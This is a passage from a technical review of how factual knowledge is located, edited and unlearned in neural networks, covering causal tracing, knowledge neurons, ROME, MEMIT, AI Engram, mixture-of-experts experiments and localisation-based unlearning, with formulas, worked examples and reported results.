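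Geva and colleagues tested this picture on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students asked to look for patterns in these passages found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The researchers then converted each value into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the key's strongest passage in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Some neurons therefore work roughly like the rule "after text like this, expect that word", but this method reveals no such rule for most of them.

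A layer's prediction usually comes from many neurons combined. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron's value vector. Researchers still find individual neurons useful to interpret. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that learns to split a network's activity into meaningful parts, and finds only a small difference in interpretability.

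The memory picture also connects the weights to the training history. Ordinary gradient descent changes a matrix $W$ by adding, for each training input $x_t$ that reaches it, an error signal $e_t$ multiplied by that input. If the matrix started as $W_0$, it responds to a new input $x$ with

$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t \cdot x).$$

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) points out that this makes any such layer a function of its training examples. Every past input acts as a key, and the ones most similar to the present input contribute most. The equation describes traces exactly, but it is no reason to expect them to be localised, because every training token adds to the same matrix. It also isn't a behavioural law, because $x_t$ and $e_t$ are internal quantities that an outsider can't observe.

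### Knowledge neurons

If each neuron is a small memory, perhaps only a few matter for a given fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for them in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is \_\_", they scored every neuron by

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha,$$

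where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the activation has the value in brackets. The integral adds up the changes in $P$ as the activation rises from zero to normal. Since only one neuron varies, the total is simply the probability with the neuron on minus the probability with it off.

A neuron that deals with grammar might also score highly, so Dai and colleagues repeated the test with several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact out of BERT's 36,864. They had adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five, so this average is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact involves. The small overlap between facts is more informative, with two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, sharing only 0.09 neurons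 on average.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Setting neurons chosen only for their high activation to zero made almost no difference. On new text from the web, the selected neurons had an average activation of 0.485 for passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer (which the researchers hid) and 0.019 for passages that mentioned only the subject.

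A 29% drop lowers a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, so most of it remains. Editing these neurons to change facts also works poorly. When Meng and colleagues did this in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before any edit.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for the internal states that carry a fact towards the output. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on the same prompt three times.

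In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers save its internal states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens before the first layer. For the Space Needle prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this is the step that lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The third run uses the same noisy input, but at one chosen token $t$ and layer $\ell$ the researchers replace the state with the saved one, $v_{(t,\ell)}$. The later layers then run normally. The effect of restoring that state is

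$$\text{effect}(t,\ell) = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised subject},\, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised subject}).$$

For instance, if the probability rose from 0.001 to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461, half of the drop caused by the noise. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where restoring a state raises the probability most. Each value in the Space Needle map comes from restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers together, so the map cannot identify a single layer.

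Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring an MLP layer's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with at most 1.6 for an attention layer's.

A large effect does not by itself show that the restored state contains "Seattle". Restoring the original input for every token of "The Space Needle" would bring back the full 0.923, even though that input only identifies the tower. A hidden state in layer 15 might also only identify the tower, and later layers might then retrieve the city.

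To test this, Meng and colleagues restored hidden states while holding the MLP layers at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers lost their effect because the MLP layers above them could no longer respond to the restored information, while states in higher layers kept most of their effect. Holding the attention layers fixed in the same way did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. So the middle MLP layers seem to add something the answer needs that the earlier states lack. This is the best evidence from tracing that these layers look up facts.

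Tracing still measures activity during one prompt, and the result can change with the wording. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for such experiments. The tool traced "Seattle" to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and to layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three sentences about the Eiffel Tower led to layers 12, 16 and 20. These are a few hand-picked examples, but the weights were the same each time, so a fact stored in them can't have moved, and the path that information took through the network must have changed.

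### Rewriting one fact with ROME

To test whether the weights of these layers hold facts, Meng and colleagues tried to replace a single fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of a middle MLP layer as the memory. Unlike Geva and colleagues, they use the combined activity of all the layer's neurons as a single key, and the layer's whole output as the value.

To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Lisbon, ROME first needs a key for the tower. It puts 50 short random texts before the words "Space Needle" and averages the neurons' activity at the last token of the name. This average is $k_*$. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Lisbon", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix $W$ to

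$$\hat{W} = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The bracket is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The fraction determines how strongly other inputs receive the same correction. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that the layer encounters in ordinary text and steers the change away from directions that many other keys share. The change is "rank one", meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this structure can reveal which layer someone has edited.

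We can apply the formula to the earlier memory with weights 3 and 1, which returns 4 for the cue $(1,1)$ and 2 for $(1,-1)$. To change the 4 to a 6, ROME adds 1 to both weights, the same edit we found by hand. If the memory should also keep returning 3 for the cue $(1,0)$, no edit can change the 4 without changing another answer. ROME then adds 0.8 to the first weight and 1.2 to the second. The first answer becomes 6, and the others shift from 2 to 1.6 and from 3 to 3.8. This edit has the smallest total squared error in the other two answers of any edit that produces the 6.

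Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements. They checked whether the edited model preferred the false answer to the true one, whether it did so after rewording, and whether it still gave the right answer for similar subjects, such as other landmarks in the same city:

| Method, on GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | Preferred after rewording | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
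| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Some edits also had effects that the researchers had not specified. After they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The edit changed more than the completion of one sentence, which supports the view that the matrix can hold something like a fact.

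But an edit can also work by overriding a fact that is still stored, and one ROME edit shows signs of this. When Benz and colleagues edited Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany, "Germany" became the model's leading candidate by layer 24. In the unedited model, no sign of South Africa appeared among the top ten candidates until layer 39. If the edit had replaced the old fact where the model normally retrieves it, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth.

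ROME edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Lisbon" will not necessarily name the Space Needle when asked for a landmark in Lisbon. Meng and colleagues take this to mean that the model stores the two directions separately.

They also found that edits carried over to new wordings best around layer 18, at the last token of the subject, which is roughly where tracing had located the facts. This agreement holds for averages over many facts, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found almost no relationship between tracing results and editing success for individual facts.

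### Many facts at once, and what researchers use now

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts under the name MEMIT. For one layer, the change is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, $R$ contains the old matrix's errors on those keys, and $C_0$ represents the keys already in use. ROME makes one new answer exact, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between all the new answers and the old ones, with a setting that controls how much the old ones count.

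MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, these are layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits with true facts, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, up from 26.4%, and 89.7% when they were reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME made the 10,000 edits one after another instead, GPT-J answered 21.0% of the edited questions and 0.9% of the unrelated ones correctly.

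*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J began to forget catastrophically after about 1,400 MEMIT edits made one fact at a time. MEMIT's success is also little evidence that facts are narrowly localised, because the method deliberately divides each fact among six layers.

ROME and MEMIT remain in common use, often through EasyEdit, a software library of editing methods. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied tracing and ROME to a model that is not a transformer. But researchers who edit facts now often skip the tracing and either use a default layer or test which layers work best. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, uses ROME at EasyEdit's default layer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) tried MEMIT at different layers and chose the ones that worked best, which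 were layers 2 to 4 in GPT-J.

### AI Engram: four criteria and a formula

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, return to the original aim of identifying a memory. They take four criteria from research on engrams in the brain and apply them to a network's weights. Suppose an image classifier has learned to recognise cats. The part of its weights that counts as the cat engram should meet these conditions:

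- Specificity: it has no effect on images of other things.
- Reactivation: it reproduces the network's internal response to cats.
- Sufficiency: adding it to a network that has not learned about cats makes that network recognise them.
- Necessity: subtracting it removes the ability to recognise cats and leaves other abilities intact.

Consider one weight matrix that learning has changed by $\Delta W$. Let $X^+$ contain the inputs that reach the matrix when the network processes the target data, here cats, and $X^-$ those from the reference data, here everything else. The engram $W^+$ should act like $\Delta W$ on the target inputs and do nothing to the reference inputs, so Kwon and colleagues minimise

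$$2\,\|(W^+ - \Delta W)X^+\|^2 + 2\,\|W^+X^-\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $W^+ = \Delta W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^\dagger$, where $\Sigma^+ = X^+X^{+\top}$ and $\Sigma^- = X^-X^{-\top}$ are the uncentred covariances, which record how strongly the inputs use each direction. The symbol $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which acts like an ordinary inverse but ignores directions in which there is no data. Since a network starts from random weights that know nothing about cats, Kwon and colleagues treat the starting point as zero and use the whole finished matrix $W$ in place of the change:

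$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^\dagger.$$

For a two-dimensional case, take the memory with weights $(3, 1)$ again. Let the target be the cue $(1,1)$, for which it returns 4, and the reference the cue $(1,-1)$, for which it returns 2. Then

$$\Sigma^+ = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^- = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^+ + \Sigma^- = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

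$$W^+ = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This engram meets all four criteria. It returns 0 for the reference cue and 4 for the target, and adding it to an empty memory is enough to produce the 4. Subtracting it from the original leaves the weights $(1,-1)$, which return 0 for the target and still 2 for the reference.

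Suppose $(1,0)$ is a second reference cue, for which the memory returns 3. The three cues cannot fit into two dimensions without overlapping. Subtracting any weights except $(0,0)$ would change at least one reference answer, so the formula gives a compromise, $W^+ = (\tfrac{4}{3}, 2)$. Subtracting it lowers the target's answer from 4 to about 0.67 but also changes the reference answers from 2 to 2.67 and from 3 to 1.67.

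MEMIT's formula subtracts exactly this engram if we set the new value for every target input to zero and give old and new inputs equal weight. AI Engram therefore resembles an edit that makes a matrix return zero for the target inputs, but Kwon and colleagues apply it to all of a network's linear layers at once.

### How well removing an engram works

Kwon and colleagues tested the method by subtracting engrams scaled by a factor $\alpha$. They began with small image models, including a classifier of ten kinds of images. They compared the edited classifier with one retrained without the forgotten class, using a score that equals 1 when the two have the same accuracy on forgotten, retained and test images. AI Engram scored 0.984, and the best other method scored 0.956. Two models retrained from different seeds scored 0.999 against each other.

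Reaching 0.984 required trying a range of strengths and settling on $\alpha = 0.6$. At $\alpha = 1$, the value the theory requires, the score was 0.930, lower than the 0.952 from further training on the other nine classes. With a hundred classes and a larger network, $\alpha = 1$ scored 0.988, compared with 0.980 for the best alternative.

Removing one of a hundred classes lowered accuracy on closely related classes, such as another kind of tree, by an average of 0.80 percentage points, and had almost no effect on unrelated classes. The method also removed groups of 20 classes from a vision transformer that recognises 1,000, with little visible effect on the remaining classes.

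The language model test used Llama-3.2-1B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on questions and answers about invented authors. The task was to forget a tenth of this material. Overall scores combine how much the model forgot, how well it kept its other abilities, and privacy, meaning how hard it is to tell from the model's outputs that it once trained on the forgotten text:

| Method | Overall | Forgetting | Other abilities | Privacy |
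|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Engram | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.645 |
| UCE, an earlier formula-based method | 0.659 | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.418 |
| SimNPO, further training | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.971 | 0.923 |
| AltPO, further training | 0.955 | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.955 |

AI Engram takes about two minutes and uses roughly a thirtieth of the computation of the methods that train the model further. It was the best in the comparison at stopping the model from repeating the forgotten answers word for word. But its low privacy score means that signs of the forgotten text remain in the model's behaviour.

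The score of 0.818 depends on adjusting the subtraction strength for each matrix according to the engram's size relative to that matrix; a single strength for the whole network scored 0.698. Measured by relative size, the engrams were concentrated in the query and key matrices, which determine which positions an attention layer reads from, and in the gate matrices, which control how active each MLP neuron becomes. Subtracting engrams from these matrices alone scored 0.819, as good as using every layer, while subtracting them from all the other matrices scored 0.238.

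The selected matrices run through all 16 layers and contain over a quarter of the model's weights. They exclude the second matrix in each MLP layer, the type that ROME edits. The two findings come from different models and can both be right. Query, key and gate matrices control what information reaches the output and how strongly, so changing them could block access to a fact that other weights still hold.

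### Whether an AI engram is a trace

Llama learned about the invented authors only during fine-tuning, so its traces of them, meaning the changes that this experience caused, must lie in the difference between the weights before and after. When Kwon and colleagues put this difference into their formula in place of the whole matrix, the overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446. They explain that removing the change in one layer alters the inputs to the next, an effect the simple formula omits, so the lower score does not show that the difference lacks the memory. Using the whole matrix works better, but it mixes what the model learned about the invented authors with everything it had learned before. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that this version identifies a working component of the finished network and does not reconstruct what training added.

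The formula also uses only the inputs to each matrix, not whether the model knows the answer, so it would return an engram even for questions about a landmark that does not exist. The presence of an engram is therefore not evidence that the model knows a fact. The engram's size or shape might still help predict whether it does, but the unlearning experiments do not test this.

### What disappears when a part is removed

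These methods locate different sorts of things:

| Method | What it picks out |
|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Activations at certain tokens and layers, during one prompt |
| Knowledge neurons | Single neurons, chosen by their effect on the answer |
| ROME and MEMIT | Directions in the weights of one or more MLP layers, where a new fact can go |
| AI Engram | The part of each weight matrix that responds to directions typical of the target inputs |

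Activations exist only while the model processes a prompt, so finding an important one does not identify the weights that produced it. If disabling some weights removes an answer, those weights contribute to the answer but may not contain it. Suppose one part of a network recognises the name "Space Needle" and another supplies "Seattle". Disabling either part removes the answer, although only the second contains information about the city. If instead two parts can each supply "Seattle", disabling one leaves the answer unchanged, so a removal test would wrongly indicate that this part plays no role.

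Both problems arise in an experiment on models much larger than GPT-2 XL. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each MLP layer consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) studied GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion weights, and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They asked each factual question in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that were more active in the languages where the model answered correctly. To avoid experts with general roles, they excluded those that were highly active for many questions.

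For each question, this picked out about 20 of GLM's 5,760 experts and 17 of Qwen's 6,144. The researchers switched them off and asked again:

| Experts switched off | Right answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Right answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

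The second row makes this stronger evidence than removal alone. If the experts only helped the model answer factual questions in general, switching off the ones found for one question should also have damaged its answers to others.

Even so, about half of GLM's correct answers and nearly two-thirds of Qwen's stayed correct. GLM lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions. Switching off the experts also corrected some wrong answers, more often than chance variation between runs would explain, which suggests that a model can sometimes retrieve a fact by another route. The method worked less well for questions that a model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, and it cannot be used when every answer is correct. It may therefore work best on facts that a model recalls least reliably.

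When Bandarkar and colleagues instead made the router favour the selected experts, the models did not answer better. The experts were often necessary but not sufficient, perhaps because they depend on information from earlier layers. The researchers also say that the experts might perform a step in retrieving a fact without storing it. The researchers needed a model's right and wrong answers to find the experts for each question, so the experiment does not show whether activity in those experts could have predicted the answers.

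## Whether a fact's location predicts where editing and unlearning succeed

If a method has found where a model stores a fact, an engineer should be able to predict, before changing any weights, that edits there will work and that edits elsewhere will work less well. Meng and colleagues had compared location with editing success only in averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, compared them one fact at a time.

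### One rule for every fact

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact they ran causal tracing, which restores saved internal states in a noisy run, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability each stretch of five MLP layers brought back. They then used ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing one MLP matrix, to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

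$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Lisbon" from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90.

Hase and colleagues found that the correlation between a fact's tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits at that layer was close to zero at most layers. At layer 6 it was −0.13, although it should be positive if location guides editing. They also fitted regressions to the edit scores from all facts and layers together. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

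The model-wide rule of editing an early or middle MLP layer predicts success well, and knowing where tracing located a particular fact adds a tenth of a percentage point. Many of the 652 facts traced most strongly to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but even for those facts, editing the usual layers is more likely to work. Tracing did help researchers find the rule, since ROME's default layer in GPT-J came from tracing results averaged over many facts. But they could have found it without tracing, by trying edits at several layers and recording which ones worked.

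Most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from poor results at the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer. Nearly every edit at those other layers worked, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But tracing added little even where there was more variation to explain. When the researchers scored the same edits on reworded prompts, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. For edits made by fine-tuning a single layer, the figures were 75.6% and 75.8%.

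Facts may be spread so widely that an edit at any layer changes part of the stored fact. To test this, Hase and colleagues selected the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added 0.2 points for these facts.

### Edits that resemble tracing

Tracing measures how a true answer comes back, while ROME inserts a false one, so the two might fail to match because the tasks differ. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing tasks. The table describes them for the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, and gives the share of variance explained by the layer alone and by the layer with tracing added:

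| Task | What the edit should do | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Produce "Sweden" | 94.7% → 94.8% | 75.6% → 75.8% |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gave when its input was noisy | 29.4% → 31.0% | 6.7% → 6.7% |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 85.7% → 85.8% | 64.3% → 64.6% |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0% → 88.0% | 38.3% → 39.3% |
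| Fact Forcing | Produce "Spain" although the university's name is noisy | 42.2% → 42.5% | 69.7% → 72.4% |

Tracing added almost nothing to predictions of editing success when the task was erasing a fact, where the fact's location ought to matter most. A modest relationship appears only in Fact Forcing, which starts from the same noisy input as tracing. There, tracing added 2.7 points for fine-tuning one layer and 3.2 points for fine-tuning five, the largest gain for any combination of task and method. Hase and colleagues attribute this relationship to the noisy input, because changing the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference in the other tasks. Fact Forcing has hardly any practical use, and even for that task, always editing an early or middle layer works better than choosing a layer by tracing.

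### Overriding a fact from somewhere else

An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact because a strong addition to the hidden state at one layer can outweigh what the other layers contribute. If layers 16 to 20 together add 5 points in favour of "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that ends up adding 8 points for "Lisbon" will change the answer to "Lisbon", whichever layers the 5 points come from. Hase and colleagues state their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also point out that it would be surprising if a fact could enter at almost any layer, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and swapping a transformer's layers around damages it badly.

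Defenders of localisation can attribute the result to overriding and still hold that tracing is correct. On this view, tracing shows where information about the answer travels during one prompt, while editing shows where an engineer can most easily change the answer. But if edits also work elsewhere, a successful edit is weak evidence that a fact is stored at the claimed location. Dai and colleagues, like many others, had relied on such evidence.

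Tracing is also hard to use for choosing a layer for each fact, because the traced layer can change with the wording. As described earlier, Benz and colleagues found that the traced layer for the Eiffel Tower's location moved between 12, 16 and 20 as they reworded the sentence. An engineer who wants one edit to work for every wording is left with three candidate layers. Hase and colleagues traced and edited each fact with the same prompt, so rewording alone can't account for their result. Benz and colleagues also edited Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL. They used the software's default, layer 17, although the traced layer was 7, and editing at layer 7 gave similar results.

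### Neurons for facts and neurons for grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether locating single neurons, a narrower target than layers, does any better. They applied Dai and colleagues' search method to grammar instead of facts, using BERT and sentences in which a word such as "this" or "these" must agree with a noun. By the usual measures, grammar was as localised as facts. The method picked out the same neuron in every noun pairing with "these" or "those", and a second neuron in 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% of the pairings with "that".

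Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words the search had not used, such as "several". But BERT still gave the correct word the higher probability in 94.8% of the sentences, down from 100%, the largest drop across four sets of sentences. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The search finds neurons that shift probabilities, but usually by too little to change the answer.

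Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, which can describe something singular, as in "scattered rioting", but is more common with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron follows how often words occur together, and that MLP weights hold patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge. If they are right about this neuron, someone could predict much of what it does by counting words in the training data.

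ROME changes answers far more reliably, but its edits depend on particular words. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to output that a person with a toothache should see a lawyer. When the prompt used "tooth pain" instead, the output was still to see a dentist.

Niu and colleagues share the doubts about tracing but reject the suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help anyone change it. They think researchers have studied too little of the mechanism, because the MLP weights are one part of a longer process and control would require studying the whole circuit, including attention.

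### Diffusion models and averaged locations

The models discussed so far, apart from BERT, generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced and edited facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. In both, tracing pointed to the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, as it had in GPT-2 XL.

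Park and Jo then compared the strength of tracing at different depths with the success of MEMIT edits there. The rank correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA and 0.33 for Dream. The result for LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues. Each data point averages many facts for a group of four neighbouring layers, and the tracing and editing scores come from different datasets, so the correlation tests the general rule about layers. A high value is also easy to get this way, because neighbouring groups share three of their four layers and two curves that fall smoothly with depth will rank the groups alike.

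In Dream, the tracing effect faded after the early and middle layers, but edits kept working in much later layers, as would happen if an edit could override a fact stored elsewhere. Two other localisation methods gave nearly the same pattern across layers, so the mismatch was probably not just an error in tracing. A smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, showed a mismatch between tokens instead of layers. Its tracing effect was strongest at the first token of the subject, but only 62% of edits succeeded there, compared with 91% at the last token.

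How sharply a model's facts were localised also did not predict how easy they were to edit. When Park and Jo compared facts for which the two models' confidence was similar, LLaDA's peak tracing effect was 18% to 57% of that in LLaMA-3, an ordinary model of the same size. Edits with a one-token answer still succeeded 92% of the time in LLaDA, compared with 98% in LLaMA-3.

### Failures that the prompt or answer gives away

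The length of the new answer mattered far more in the diffusion models:

| Tokens in the new answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

This prediction requires splitting text into the model's tokens, but not examining any weights. Park and Jo traced the problem to the way the models generate text. They had calculated each edit with every blank in the answer empty, but the model fills the blanks one at a time, and the edit often stopped working once part of the answer was in place. When they included partly filled answers in the calculation and edited the same layers, the success rate for four-token answers rose to 73% in LLaDA and 80% in Dream. So understanding the mechanism did improve the edits here, but the useful knowledge was about how the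 model produces an answer, not where it stores one.

A worse kind of failure is also visible in advance. Earlier research had found that a single ROME edit can ruin a whole model when the subject is one token long and comes first in the prompt. Benz and colleagues tried three new cases in GPT-2 XL. Changing "China is located on the continent of" to end in "Antarctica" made the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, about 50 times higher. An edit about Sri Lanka, which is more than one token, did no such damage, and neither did one about Germany in the middle of a sentence. The harmful edit also changed the weights by an amount about three orders of magnitude outside the normal range. An engineer could therefore catch it by looking at the prompt or by measuring the size of the change, and neither check requires knowing where the model stores anything about China.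 (A corrected version of ROME avoids the problem.)

### Choosing which weights should unlearn

In controlled experiments, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that the assumption that one can remove knowledge effectively by identifying and modifying particular parameters does not hold (*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*). Many unlearning methods rely on this assumption, changing only a small set of weights linked to the unwanted knowledge to try to leave everything else intact. Knowing a fact's location looks more useful for unlearning than for editing because unlearning aims to remove something already in the network.

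One possible objection is that the localisation methods were inaccurate. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Storage Is Not Strategy* by putting invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of weights, either the model's own or those of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable matrices. A localisation score distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers then unlearned each of 36 facts through each set of weights to see which worked better.

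Unlearning through the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. Choosing the place where the fact was stored would have been right for only 17. The rule "always use the adapter" therefore gives more correct choices than knowing exactly where each fact is stored, and someone who already follows the rule could gain at most one more correct choice from any further information. This is the same pattern as in GPT-J, but here the location was known, so errors in finding it can't explain the result. However, the experiment offered only two places, and one was nearly always better.

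Qian and colleagues suggest estimating the effect of a change instead of looking for the stored fact. For each group of weights, they predict what a small unlearning step would do if only those weights could move. Let $F$ be the predicted forgetting and $N$ the size of the predicted effect on unrelated behaviour. Let $D$ be the predicted damage to ordinary abilities or to specially protected ones, whichever is larger, or zero if neither would suffer. All of these estimates come from gradients at the start of unlearning. The group's score is

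$$\frac{F - D}{N + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With an unrelated effect of 1 in both cases, a group with predicted forgetting of 5 and damage of 4 scores about 1, while a group with forgetting of 3 and damage of 0.5 scores about 2.5. The second group may have a weaker link to the fact and still be the better one to change.

Qian and colleagues combined this score with a procedure that can revise the choice of weights partway through unlearning. On questions about invented authors, the combination beat ten other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons. Its lead over choosing weights at random was only 0.005 with one unlearning objective and 0.007 with another, compared with 0.033 and 0.162 over choosing by the storage score. These leads suggest that random choice did better than storage-based choice and six other methods under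 both objectives. They warn, however, that the leads combine results from different evaluation runs, so the exact order deserves little trust. On *LACUNA* (2026), a benchmark that sets where facts will be stored before the model learns them, the ranking of methods under a third objective changed with the type of personal data and the random seed.

The best weights to change also depended on the objective. The sets of weights that the score selected for the first two objectives had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.143. If the sets were the same size, they shared about a quarter of their weights. A fact's location doesn't change with the objective, so location alone can't explain why the selected weights differed so much.

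### What counts as success

However, in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani et al. (2025) report that fine-tuning only the weights their method identified as critical for the examples to be forgotten balanced forgetting and accuracy better than earlier methods did. They also say that their way of locating weights works well with other unlearning algorithms. This suggests that some ways of choosing weights are better than others, which is compatible with Qian and colleagues' results, but it does not show that the best weights to choose are the ones where the information is stored.

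*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers a more specific defence by arguing that tracing locates the wrong stage. A model first looks up a fact and later extracts the part that the question asks for. Tracing favours components with a large effect on the output, which can include ones that only do the extracting. Changing those leaves the fact in the hidden state, where a different question might still get it out. To find the lookup stage for facts about sports, the researchers trained small classifiers on the activity of different layers and checked where the correct sport became readable. They expected changes to the lookup layers to last better.

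Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two models and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. The methods mostly stopped the models from using the vectors. When the researchers removed the vectors directly, the models lost the associated knowledge and became less vulnerable to attempts to extract it.

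Overriding would have this effect, changing the answer while leaving the old fact in place. Hase and colleagues' scores don't distinguish overriding from deletion, because an edit that overrides "Seattle" and one that deletes it both raise the probability of "Lisbon". So location might predict how well a change resists attempts to undo it, even though it doesn't predict whether the answer changes. To measure how much location improves that prediction, researchers would have to compare located and unlocated changes that look equally successful at first and see which ones an attacker can reverse.

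### A map made before training

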